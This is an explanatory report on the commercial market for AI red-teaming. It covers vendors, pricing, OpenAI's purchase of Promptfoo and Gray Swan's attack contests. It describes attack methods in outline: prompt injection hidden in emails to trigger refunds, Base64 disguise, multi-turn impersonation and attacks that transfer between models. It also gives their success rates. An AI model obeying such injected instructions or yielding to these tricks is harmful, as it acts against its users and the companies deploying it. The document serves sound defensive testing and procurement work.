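# Commercial red-teaming vendors and the market for adversarial AI testing

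## What AI red-teaming vendors sell and who buys it

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails or causes harm. The name comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security. AI developers (companies that train general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) do much of this work with their own staff, but they also buy it from vendors. Enterprise buyers, such as banks, airlines and software companies that use other companies' models or build products on them, also hire vendors. A vendor in this market is a firm paid to attack its clients' AI systems or to supply the tools and testers for doing so.

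Red teaming differs from benchmarking, which tests every model with the same fixed questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes red-teamers as evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations and openings for misuse, and who can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. Results therefore depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can reach, and researchers have questioned whether the findings are reproducible. Teams with little access or few resources also often miss bugs, so a buyer cannot tell from a clean report alone whether the risk is low or the test was weak.

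### The basic terms

Suppose a travel company runs a support assistant on a model it rents from an AI developer. The assistant answers questions, reads customers' emails and can issue refunds.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a disguised request that gets it to help forge a passport. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, an email to a support desk might contain instructions that lead the assistant to issue a refund nobody approved. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, while a prompt injection can come from someone who never uses the chat. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 list of top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that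 publishes free security guidance), as reproduced by the software firm Respan.

A guardrail is a separate filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs while a system runs. The travel company's guardrail might stop a reply that contains another customer's card number. A commercial example is Centor, a set of filtering models from the startup Fiddler AI. The company says the models add less than 80 milliseconds to each request (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

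The judge is the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. For the assistant's answer about passports, the judge must decide whether it contains real instructions or only a confident-sounding imitation of them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targeted behaviours, that the judge counts as successes. These two measures can give very different figures for the same test. If testers try 40 forbidden requests five times each, and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed across 8 different requests, the rate is 5% by attempt but 20% by behaviour.

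### A paid engagement, from scope to retest

The order of work is fairly settled. NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that contributed to OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, summarises the manual's eight phases. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) and OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* outline much the same sequence. For the travel company, it would go roughly like this.

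The client and vendor first agree on the scope, which covers what to attack and which failures would cause harm. A poor choice limits the rest of the work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the building, but they look suspicious to employees, which makes it harder to test whether a smooth talker can get past the staff. Similarly, a travel company that tests only whether its assistant will write something offensive won't learn how it handles refunds.

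In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) want AI red teams to adopt the practices of the older cyber red teams, including red lines that testers must not cross, agreed timelines for disclosing, fixing and publishing flaws, and legal protection for testers who act in good faith. Testers may get access to only the public chat window, or also to the assistant's standing instructions, logs and tool definitions. According to research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), "black-box" access, which lets testers see only inputs and outputs, is too little for many rigorous audits. A sensible client would give testers a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a refund function that moves no money.

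The testers then work out which family of models runs the assistant, sometimes from how it refuses an unsafe request. They also map every route by which outside text reaches the model, which here are the chat box, the inbox, attachments and any web page the assistant opens.

The next step is to generate attacks. Japan AISI has testers try individual prompts before they attack the whole system, and allows both automated and manual testing. Individual prompts can show whether the model will produce forbidden text, but testers have to attack the whole system to learn whether a doctored email can trigger a refund, or whether false information stored in the assistant's memory can cause damage beyond one conversation. Attack software takes a goal from a library, rewrites it in many forms, sends each version, checks the reply and tries again. Human testers can't try as many attacks, and clients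 pay for them mainly to find weaknesses that no library covers yet.

A large automated red-teaming run produces more replies than anyone will read, so a model usually judges most of them. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that OWASP advises buyers to expect a human check of severe findings. Models also answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so testers keep logs that let someone else replay an attack, and they count repeated tries. One measure in the OWASP manual, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an attack works 2% of the time, an attacker with 50 independent tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

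The report sets out what data the attacks exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe each finding is, in terms that executives, engineers and compliance staff can each use. The client does most of the fixing, and the best fix is often a change outside the model. The travel company, for example, could require a person to sign off on every refund above a certain sum. In the manual's last phase, testers pair each confirmed attack with a rule for detecting it and save the attack as a regression test, which runs automatically whenever the software changes.

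A retest repeats the old attacks, with variants, to catch a filter that has only learned their exact wording. Its results don't stay valid for long. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding about one version of a model needs review when an updated version replaces it, and that it should not be carried over to a different setting or set of users. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion in some cases holds for only days or weeks. Vendors benefit from this because it turns a single job into a subscription.

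Every step in this sequence depends on the client's cooperation, but little compels the client to cooperate. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), organisations often give red teams too few resources, restrict the attacks they may try, or have no means of enforcing repairs. Sinha and colleagues find that AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms either.

### Who sells what to whom

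In April 2026 OWASP published its *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026*. *OWASP Q2 2026 AI Update* (Modalavalasa, 2026) notes that this was OWASP's first landscape devoted to red teaming alone. Modalavalasa writes for Straiker, a vendor that appears in the landscape. Vendors help write much of OWASP's material, and OWASP describes its online directory, *AI Security Landscape*, as neither complete nor an endorsement. The directory is good evidence that a product exists but no evidence that it works. The table combines the directory with press accounts and research from 2026.

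| Product | AI developers | Enterprise buyers | Governments | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack software | Promptfoo (now part of OpenAI) | F5, SPLX (Zscaler), Straiker | – | – |
| Expert teams | Alice, Irregular, SecureBio | Alice | – | – |
| Crowds of testers | Gray Swan, Bugcrowd, HackerOne | – | – | – |
| Evaluation inside a consultancy | Accenture | – | – | – |

A dash means that those sources name no seller for that pairing. Such sales may still happen, since many clients keep their names and models out of the press.

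Attack software is the most crowded category. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026), from a small comparison site, lists ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms. Vendors advertise how many attacks their tools include, but the figures are hard to compare. For Dreadnode, a startup that launches simulated attacks on AI agents (models that act through software tools), Deutscher reports more than 100 breach tactics, while Agent Security Index counts over 70 attack strategies, 600 "transforms" (ways of rewriting an attack) and 130 "scorers" (automated judges). Neither count measures coverage, which is how much of the range of possible failures a test has examined. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes coverage as the main aim of red teaming, but concedes that the discipline has no coherent theory behind it.

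Expert teams sell judgement and specialist knowledge. Alice, an Israeli firm formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet and now uses that archive to test models. Its researchers try to break a model before release with malicious prompts and simulated tasks (Dina, 2026, *Schwartz*). Alice names Anthropic, Google and Cohere as clients, though its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, would not say which models it had tested. Irregular and SecureBio focus more narrowly on catastrophic risks, such as models helping with major cyberattacks or biological weapons.

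In a related service, red teams attack an AI company's networks and stored model weights rather than the behaviour of its models. According to *AI Security Priorities*, commercial teams can generally imitate persistent criminal groups and some leading cyber-capable institutions, but none can fully simulate a well-resourced state.

Crowds cost less per person and bring in a wider range of people. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts the participants in earlier exercises into expert red-teamers, experts in a subject such as medicine, and crowdworkers. The most common commercial form of crowd testing is the bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records that OpenAI runs its bounty through Bugcrowd and Anthropic runs an invitation-only one through HackerOne. The sponsor decides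 which flaws qualify. Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its reward programme, and many bounties exclude misuse and harmful content altogether. Gray Swan instead runs public competitions for prizes.

Evaluation inside a consultancy is the newest product, and its one clear example is the practice that Accenture has set up with Anthropic.

The two main groups of buyers, model developers and enterprises, want different things. A developer releases one model to millions of people and needs to know the worst that any of them could get out of it, while an enterprise cares about one deployment. Alice's enterprise clients, for instance, write their own policies on top of the developer's safeguards and run simulated attacks to find data leaks and compliance gaps. According to Help Net Security, most enterprise systems are still fairly simple: customer chatbots,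 assistants for staff, and search over company documents. This helps explain why packaged software sells so well to enterprises.

Governments mostly supply the market with free material. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, and Japan's institute publishes its method. Insurers are even less directly involved. Brundage and colleagues list them, along with users, investors and policymakers, among those who need a reliable way to check that promised safeguards exist. They also recommend that insurers help pay for reviews of audit quality, but this isn't evidence that insurers buy red-teaming. An insurer covering the travel company would want to read the red team's report, but the travel company would have ordered it, chosen its scope and decided which pages to pass on.

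### First, second and third parties

Longpre and colleagues place evaluators on a spectrum of independence from the developer. The developer does first-party testing in-house, a contractor it pays does second-party testing, and an independent body does third-party testing. They argue that third-party testing has practical as well as ethical benefits, because far more people work outside an AI company than in it, and these outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks, have no stake in the result, and can react quickly when a new problem appears.

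Most vendors are second-party, hired by the organisation that owns the system, because that organisation usually has the strongest motive to pay for the test. Control over access also favours this arrangement. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe without an invitation risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluation of leading developers typically happens when the developer opts in or commissions it, and that the developer controls the terms either way. Brundage and colleagues add that these terms are set in bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can give the developer substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

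Second-party testing is still useful. A client that wants to fix its product has good reason to hire a rigorous tester, and a contractor under a confidentiality agreement may see material that outsiders will not. But others who rely on the published findings cannot see what the contract excluded. Developers' own policies do not fill this gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria and found that most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red teaming.

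Some arrangements don't fit this scheme well. When the travel company hires a vendor, that vendor is a second party to the travel company but a complete outsider to the developer of the underlying model. The vendor can attack the deployed assistant, but neither it nor the travel company is likely to have the developer's internal information, which Kalkar and colleagues say enterprise companies rarely get. Promptfoo's software became a first-party tool at OpenAI when OpenAI bought the firm, but other companies still use it to test their own products. Bounty hunters choose their own methods, as third parties do, but work within a scope that the developer sets. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI developer with access close to an employee's, are even harder to classify.

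### How much money is in it

Few of these firms publish revenue, so funding rounds and takeovers are the best available measure of their size. These reflect what investors and acquirers expect rather than what customers spend.

Three funding rounds in the summer of 2026 totaled $304 million. Alice raised $140 million in August, which doubled its total funding to $280 million. Dina reports estimates of Alice's value from $700 million to nearly $1 billion. HiddenLayer, which protects companies' AI systems, raised $100 million (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*), twice as much as in its previous round in September 2023. Straiker raised $64 million, according to *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026), which also lists Pillar Security, a much smaller competitor that had raised a $9 million seed round in April 2025.

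Larger security and software companies are buying these firms. Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and the software company Anaconda announced it was buying Enkrypt AI in August 2026. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million. About four-fifths of that was for Fiddler, which sells guardrails as well as pre-launch testing, which would leave roughly $100 million for Dreadnode, which specializes in attacks.

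Because of that split, the funding totals are not a reliable measure of the red-teaming market's size. HiddenLayer raised its money to expand protection of systems in use, and Straiker sells monitoring along with its tests. By these figures, investors have put several hundred million dollars into firms that do some red teaming, but nobody outside the firms can say how much of that money pays for red teaming.

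Of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index compares, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. It offers a free plan, plans at $149 and $1,499 a month, and negotiated prices for larger contracts. The index also covers ten open-source tools, including Nvidia's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and the free edition of Promptfoo. Because so much attack software is free, vendors have to charge for something else, such as running the tests continuously, interpreting the results or blocking the attacks that get through.

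## Promptfoo: how a testing tool earns money, and its purchase by OpenAI

Promptfoo is a program that attacks AI applications automatically. It has a free edition that anyone can use, and the startup behind it earns money from large companies that need more than that edition allows. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the startup. Companies that test their products with Promptfoo therefore now rely on a tool owned by an AI developer, and those products may use models from OpenAI or one of its competitors.

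### How the software attacks an application

Automated red teaming generally involves three models. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from the security firm NVISO, describes them as a target, which is the system under test; an attacker, which writes hostile prompts; and a judge. Promptfoo follows this pattern, and the user mainly has to describe the application.

According to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, the user tells the software how to reach the assistant being tested and writes a short statement of its purpose, including who will use it and what they should be able to see and do. For its support assistant, the travel company might write that customers may see only their own bookings and that no refund is issued without a valid booking number. The attacker uses this statement to write attacks, and the judge uses it to grade replies. If the company leaves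 out a rule, the software may never test that rule.

The user then picks plugins and strategies. A plugin writes attacks aimed at one kind of failure, such as revealing another customer's data or obeying instructions hidden in a document. A strategy changes how the attack is delivered. Simple strategies disguise the text, for example by encoding it in Base64, which turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits that a filter may not recognise. More complex ones spread the attack over a long conversation. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, counts 134 plugins. The default in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* is five tests per plugin, so a scan with all of them would include about 670 attacks before any strategy adds variants.

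Next, according to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the software sends an attack and the judge grades the reply. If the attack fails, the software uses the earlier attempts to write a new one, and repeats this until an attack succeeds or it reaches a maximum number of tries. For instance, the travel assistant might refuse a blunt request for a stranger's itinerary but grant a later one from someone claiming to be the stranger's spouse, stuck at an airport. Because the software stops at the first success, it shows that a weakness exists but not how often an attacker could exploit it. The result also depends on the maximum number of tries.

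The final report sorts the failures by type and severity, shows the messages that caused them and suggests fixes. The settings are stored in a file that developers can keep with their code, so they can run the same scan before every release.

Users can also give the judge their own rules, which override the standard ones. Promptfoo's example is a financial assistant that may mention funds by name but fails if it gives specific investment advice. Some adjustment is unavoidable because only the company being tested knows its own policy, but it also lets that company decide what counts as a failure. An outsider therefore needs the judge's instructions as well as the score to interpret a clean Promptfoo report.

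### What is free and what costs money

Promptfoo's code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change it, even in a commercial product. The free edition works with every model provider that Promptfoo supports and includes all the features for non-adversarial testing. Its main limit is 10,000 red-teaming probes a month.

Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits* defines a probe as a single request to the target and counts each turn of a conversation separately. A scan that sends 500 one-message attacks uses 500 probes, so a small team could run it 20 times a month within the free allowance of 10,000. If each attack takes ten messages, the team can run it only twice. Once users pass the limit, they cannot start a new scan until the first of the next month. Sacra gives the example of a company that scans 50 applications every week. At 500 probes a scan, it would use 100,000 probes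 in four weeks, ten times the free allowance.

Promptfoo attributes the limit to the cost of running the models that write and grade the attacks. That cost only partly explains the limit, which according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* also applies to people who supply their own models, even on their own machines. The limit also counts only requests to the user's own system, not the calls to the attacker and judge that cost Promptfoo money. It therefore also separates hobbyists and small teams from companies that test often enough to pay.

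Those companies can buy one of two paid editions. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists what the Enterprise edition adds, including a higher limit, continuous monitoring, shared dashboards, compliance reports and guaranteed support. The On-Premise edition runs entirely on the customer's infrastructure. Promptfoo doesn't publish a price for either edition and gives each customer a quote.

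Most of these additions help a large organisation manage its testing, and fewer make the attacks stronger. Sacra describes the free edition as Promptfoo's main way of finding customers: engineers adopt it without speaking to a salesperson, and their employer starts paying when several teams need to share results or show them to a compliance department. Dashboards and reports also earn better margins than attacks, since every attack uses computing power.

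### Subscriptions, day rates and payment per finding

A subscription is one of three common ways to charge for red teaming. Expert teams can charge for their time, and bug bounties pay for each valid flaw. (Prize competitions are a variant of payment for results.)

| Way of charging | What the buyer pays for | Cost if the test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Use of the software, often up to a limit | Full price |
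| Day rate | The testers' time | Full price |
| Payment per finding | Each flaw the buyer accepts | Only the cost of running the programme |

Enkrypt AI's published prices give a rough idea of what a subscription costs. Its $149-a-month plan comes to $1,788 a year, and its $1,499-a-month plan comes to $17,988. A two-week expert test takes ten working days, so one tester charging about $1,800 a day would cost as much as a year of the larger plan. Two testers would cost the same if each charged about $900 a day. If the buyer repeated the test every quarter, a single tester would have to charge less than $450 a day to cost less than the larger plan.

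This comparison is too favourable to the software, because a subscription doesn't include anyone to run it. Someone at the client has to describe the application, choose the attacks, check the judge's decisions and fix the problems found. An engineer who spends one day a week on this works about 50 days a year, five times the labour of a two-week test by one expert. The software also doesn't replace the expert's search for attacks that no library covers.

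Payment per finding seems to carry the least financial risk for the buyer, who pays no rewards if nobody finds anything. But the buyer learns little from a month without findings, because the testers may have spent their time on a better-paid target. The method also rewards testers for finding many easy flaws quickly, unless the buyer pays much more for serious ones. At $1,499 per accepted flaw, one finding a month would cost the buyer as much as Enkrypt's larger plan.

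Buyers can't easily compare subscriptions either, since vendors meter different things. SplxAI's *Pricing* lists a one-off 110 credits on the free plan and 2,000 credits a month on the professional plan (Zscaler has since bought SplxAI, a Promptfoo competitor). Both companies also count probes, but SplxAI uses the word for a category of test, such as a check for leaked instructions, while Promptfoo uses it for a single message. SplxAI's free plan includes two probes and Promptfoo's includes 10,000.

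### From a side project to part of OpenAI

Ian Webster began writing Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading the language model engineering team at Discord, a chat service. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Discord was shipping AI products to 200 million users, and existing security scanners could not test for prompt injection or for chatbots making unauthorized promises. Webster founded the company with Michael D'Angelo in 2024. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5 million first round that July, and Insight Partners led an $18.4 million second round a year later. The two rounds total $23.4 million, although CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* puts the total at about $22 million.

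Press accounts of Promptfoo's value differ more widely. CRN gives about $119 million, while Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, gives $86 million, though both cite PitchBook, a database of private companies. The lower figure is easier to trace, because Kovacs ties it to the July 2025 investment and Sacra gives almost the same value, $85.5 million, for just after that round. CRN doesn't date its figure. Neither figure is the price OpenAI paid, which the two companies did not disclose.

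Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, rely on the tool. That is at least 125 companies. The Next Web reports that just over 30 Fortune 500 companies, or about 6%, were using the paid platform in July 2025. Both figures can be true because the founders seem to count teams on the free edition, and a team may be a handful of engineers. If the figures were from the same month, roughly a quarter of the Fortune 500 companies using Promptfoo would have been paying for it, but they are eight months apart, and the number of paying customers may have grown a good deal in between.

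OpenAI announced the purchase on March 9, 2026, when Promptfoo had a staff of 23. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, a platform it had launched about a month earlier for companies to create and run AI agents. Frontier gives agents access to customer records, internal ticketing tools and other live systems. A company is unlikely to allow that without some evidence that the agents are safe, so a testing tool helps OpenAI sell the platform.

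### What has changed since the purchase

OpenAI and the founders promised to keep developing the open-source project, and the founders also said it would keep supporting a range of providers and models. So far they have kept both promises. Agent Security Index found that on November 9, 2026, the code was still under the MIT licence, had been changed that day, and had had a new release two weeks earlier. About 27,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with roughly 10,000 for Nvidia's garak. Promptfoo still advertises side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and its documentation explains how to use one of Anthropic's Claude models as the judge.

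OpenAI has also made Promptfoo more central to its business. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced it was winding down Evals, its service for testing model outputs, and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement. OpenAI's *Working with evals* gives the closing date as November 30. This gives OpenAI's customers a strong reason to learn Promptfoo, and OpenAI would have trouble abandoning the tool without stranding them.

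OpenAI's *Red teaming* offers large customers a separate managed service for testing applications and agents, and directs people who want an open-source tool to Promptfoo. Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have permission to test. They also need OpenAI's written consent before using the service to analyse or report flaws in anyone else's code. These restrictions are a common precaution against misuse, but they make the service poorly suited to outside researchers.

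### Whether the tool is still neutral

The fullest case against the purchase is in *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* (2026), a post on a little-known personal blog. The post concedes that the software may run exactly as before and that its results may be sound, but argues that the purchase changes what a company can claim about those results. A bank with a chatbot based on an OpenAI model could once tell its regulator that an independent tool had found no serious prompt injection flaw, but now the model's supplier owns the tool. The post compares this to an audit firm buying a stake in the company it audits.

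Rashed, in *Why I built a neutral LLM eval framework after Promptfoo joined OpenAI*, also sees a conflict of interest when AI developers own the tools that test AI, though he makes a competing tool and gains if readers agree. Sacra expects the purchase to hurt Promptfoo's sales, because companies that use models from several developers may prefer a vendor with no ties to any of them, even if Promptfoo tests every model equally well. None of these three critics points to a result skewed in OpenAI's favour.

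How much the objection matters depends on who will read the results. A travel company looking for bugs in its own assistant can read each failed conversation and decide whether the problem is real. Many of the problems will be the company's own mistakes, such as a refund tool that never checks the booking number, and OpenAI has little reason to hide those. The conflict of interest matters more when a company shows a clean report to a regulator or a customer, or uses Promptfoo to choose between models. In January 2025, Promptfoo published research on censorship in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. If it published the same research today, readers would reasonably treat it as OpenAI's account of a competitor.

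The defence rests mainly on the open code. Anyone can inspect it for signs of favouritism, and if OpenAI neglected the project or used it for its own ends, other developers could copy the code and continue the work independently. This is a real safeguard, but it covers only part of the product. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, many attack types run only on Promptfoo's servers, including those for harmful content, bias, unauthorised data access and prompt injection. Several of the more elaborate strategies do too. Users can read the program that requests these attacks but can't inspect the system that writes them, and developers who copied the code would have to build a replacement for that system.

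Promptfoo's servers also raise a question of confidentiality, because by default they receive the description of the application and, for grading, each attack and the target's reply. If the travel company's assistant runs on a Claude model, this means sending a record of its weaknesses to a company owned by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Users who enter an OpenAI key send much of the same material through their own OpenAI account instead. They can choose a different provider, but some attack types will still need Promptfoo's servers. To run every attack type without sending data outside, users need On-Premise, one of the paid editions.

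Changing the judge is easier, although Promptfoo's documentation is confusing about the relevant setting. One page says it controls which model grades the replies, and another says it controls which model writes the attacks. A buyer who works out which is correct can run a fairly good check for bias. The buyer saves a set of attacks, sends them to an OpenAI model and a competitor's, and has people or a third company's model grade both sets of replies. This would quickly reveal a judge that was lenient towards OpenAI.

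This check can't reveal attacks that are missing from the set. TinyFish's *Who owns the trust layer*, a newsletter from another software vendor, warns that commercial incentives can gradually change what gets tested without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, an owner could be slow to add attacks that embarrass its own models. OpenAI also keeps some attack methods private. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to harden its GPT-5.6 model against prompt injection, then decided it worked too well to release. Promptfoo's users can't run GPT-Red against their own systems, and OpenAI controls whether they ever get anything like it.

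OpenAI's models could also gain an advantage without any change to the tool. If OpenAI trained its models to resist Promptfoo's attacks, they would score better on Promptfoo than against attacks they weren't trained to resist. Competitors could train on the public attacks too, but only OpenAI controls the attacks that run on Promptfoo's servers. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but a buyer comparing models would be wise to add attacks from a second source. *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* suggests garak. It has fewer features, but its owner, Nvidia, mainly sells chips to AI developers and does not depend on any one of them looking safe.

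## Gray Swan: paying a crowd of testers through prize competitions

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh startup founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, pays members of the public to attack AI models. It runs contests on a website called the Arena, where people compete for prize money by getting models to break their rules. AI developers sponsor the contests to learn what many strangers could do to their models. Gray Swan has held 19 contests since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results.

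### How a contest works

The prize money comes from sponsors. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the main sponsor of a 2025 contest on AI agents, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which offered $300,000. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists four corporate sponsors: Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI.

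Gray Swan and its partners write the scenarios. In each one, they give an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, and tell participants which rule to make the agent break. In one scenario, the agent is a medical clerk that may show patients only their own records, and participants succeed if they get another patient's records. New scenarios appear every week so that latecomers can still win prizes. The models have invented names, and under the 2025 rules anyone who tried to identify them risked disqualification.

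The public contests use models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards. Kahn reports that Gray Swan vets the participants in these private contests and has them sign confidentiality agreements.

In 2025 an AI judge gave an instant verdict on each entry, and participants who disagreed could appeal to a person. According to Gray Swan's summary of the results, UK AISI helped calibrate the AI judge and handled the appeals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system from a later contest. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as making a payment, and a model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10. The program's verdict is less open to dispute than the model's score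 because the agent either took the action or didn't. Entries had to score above 7. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not test it on this one.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the firm divided the $171,800 prize fund in 2025:

| Prize | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leaderboards for breaking the most targets | $86,000 |
| Pools divided among successful attacks | $45,000 |
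| Bounties for the first person to break a model on all of a wave's targets | $25,800 |
| Examples of models refusing harmless requests | $10,000 |
| First successes by newcomers | $5,000 |

On the leaderboards, a second success against the same model and target earned no extra points, but participants could earn more by trying the same attack on other models and targets. The ten people with the most successes also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors from among its participants (Gray Swan, 2025), so the contests also serve as a way to recruit.

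Dziemian and colleagues report that each participating developer received the attacks from their contest that were aimed at its own models and at open-weight models, which anyone can download. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received all the attacks. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. None of those 95 worked on any closed model. This keeps most of the working attacks away from criminals, but it also means a business that rents a closed model can't see how people broke it. Gray Swan built a benchmark from the attacks and offers to run the full version on request.

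### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from Gray Swan and UK AISI, covers the contest that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 scenarios. Only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (over 62,000), but participants broke every model at least once on every behaviour they targeted.

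Instructions hidden in outside data had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The paper defines success rates by user session, which probably explains why both are above 3.4%. The travel company should therefore be more concerned about attacks in the messages its assistant reads from its inbox than about attacks typed into the chat.

Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant to attack. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had practised on the other models, and the paper warns that this may have made it look weaker than it was. The same caution applies to any contest that adds models at different times.

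The researchers also tried attacks that had succeeded against one model on the others, and many worked again. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan researcher Zou puts the share that carried over at 15% to 50%. Attacks that beat a robust model tended to beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, which needed only a new harmful request each time, worked on 58% of the behaviours tested with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

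Gray Swan then saved 4,700 of the best attacks as a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one try per behaviour, and on nearly 100% for most models with ten tries. A company that switches to another developer's model after a bad test may therefore still be vulnerable to many of the same attacks.

### The contests of 2026

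The contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 was harder to win because participants had to hijack an agent through outside data and keep any sign of the attack out of its final reply to the user. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against even Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successful attacks on every model were still accumulating at a roughly steady rate when the contest closed, so there were almost certainly more to find.

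The researchers took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model's resistance to attacks collected from a weak one is therefore poor evidence that the strong model is safe.

The newest contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. Gray Swan's tracker ranks 24 models by how often attempts succeeded, from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contest appears to have drawn 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, although these totals cover 26 models rather than 24. About one in four participants (1,179) succeeded at least once.

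Fewer people can now do this work well. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that clever participants in the first contest in 2024 could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people interested. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises a network of more than 23,000 people, about five times as many as the tracker counts for November.

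### What an attack costs

The table divides each prize fund by the number of attempts and by the number of successes. The figures for the 2024 contest come from Gray Swan, which reports 10,000 submissions but not how many succeeded.

| Contest | Participants | Prize fund | Prize money per attempt | Prize money per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest, 2024 | 631 | $40,000 | 40 cents | – |
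| Agent contest, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | 9.5 cents | $2.77 |
| Prompt injection contest, reported in 2026 | 464 | $40,000 | 14.7 cents | $4.63 |

These prices are low partly because most of the labour costs very little. If each attempt in the 2025 contest took one minute, participants worked 30,000 hours in total for an average of less than $6 an hour. Prize money also doesn't cover writing the scenarios, the computing power for 1.8 million attempts, judging, Gray Swan's own staff or the developer's work to fix what the crowd finds. UK AISI supplied the human judges, so British taxpayers paid for some of the work.

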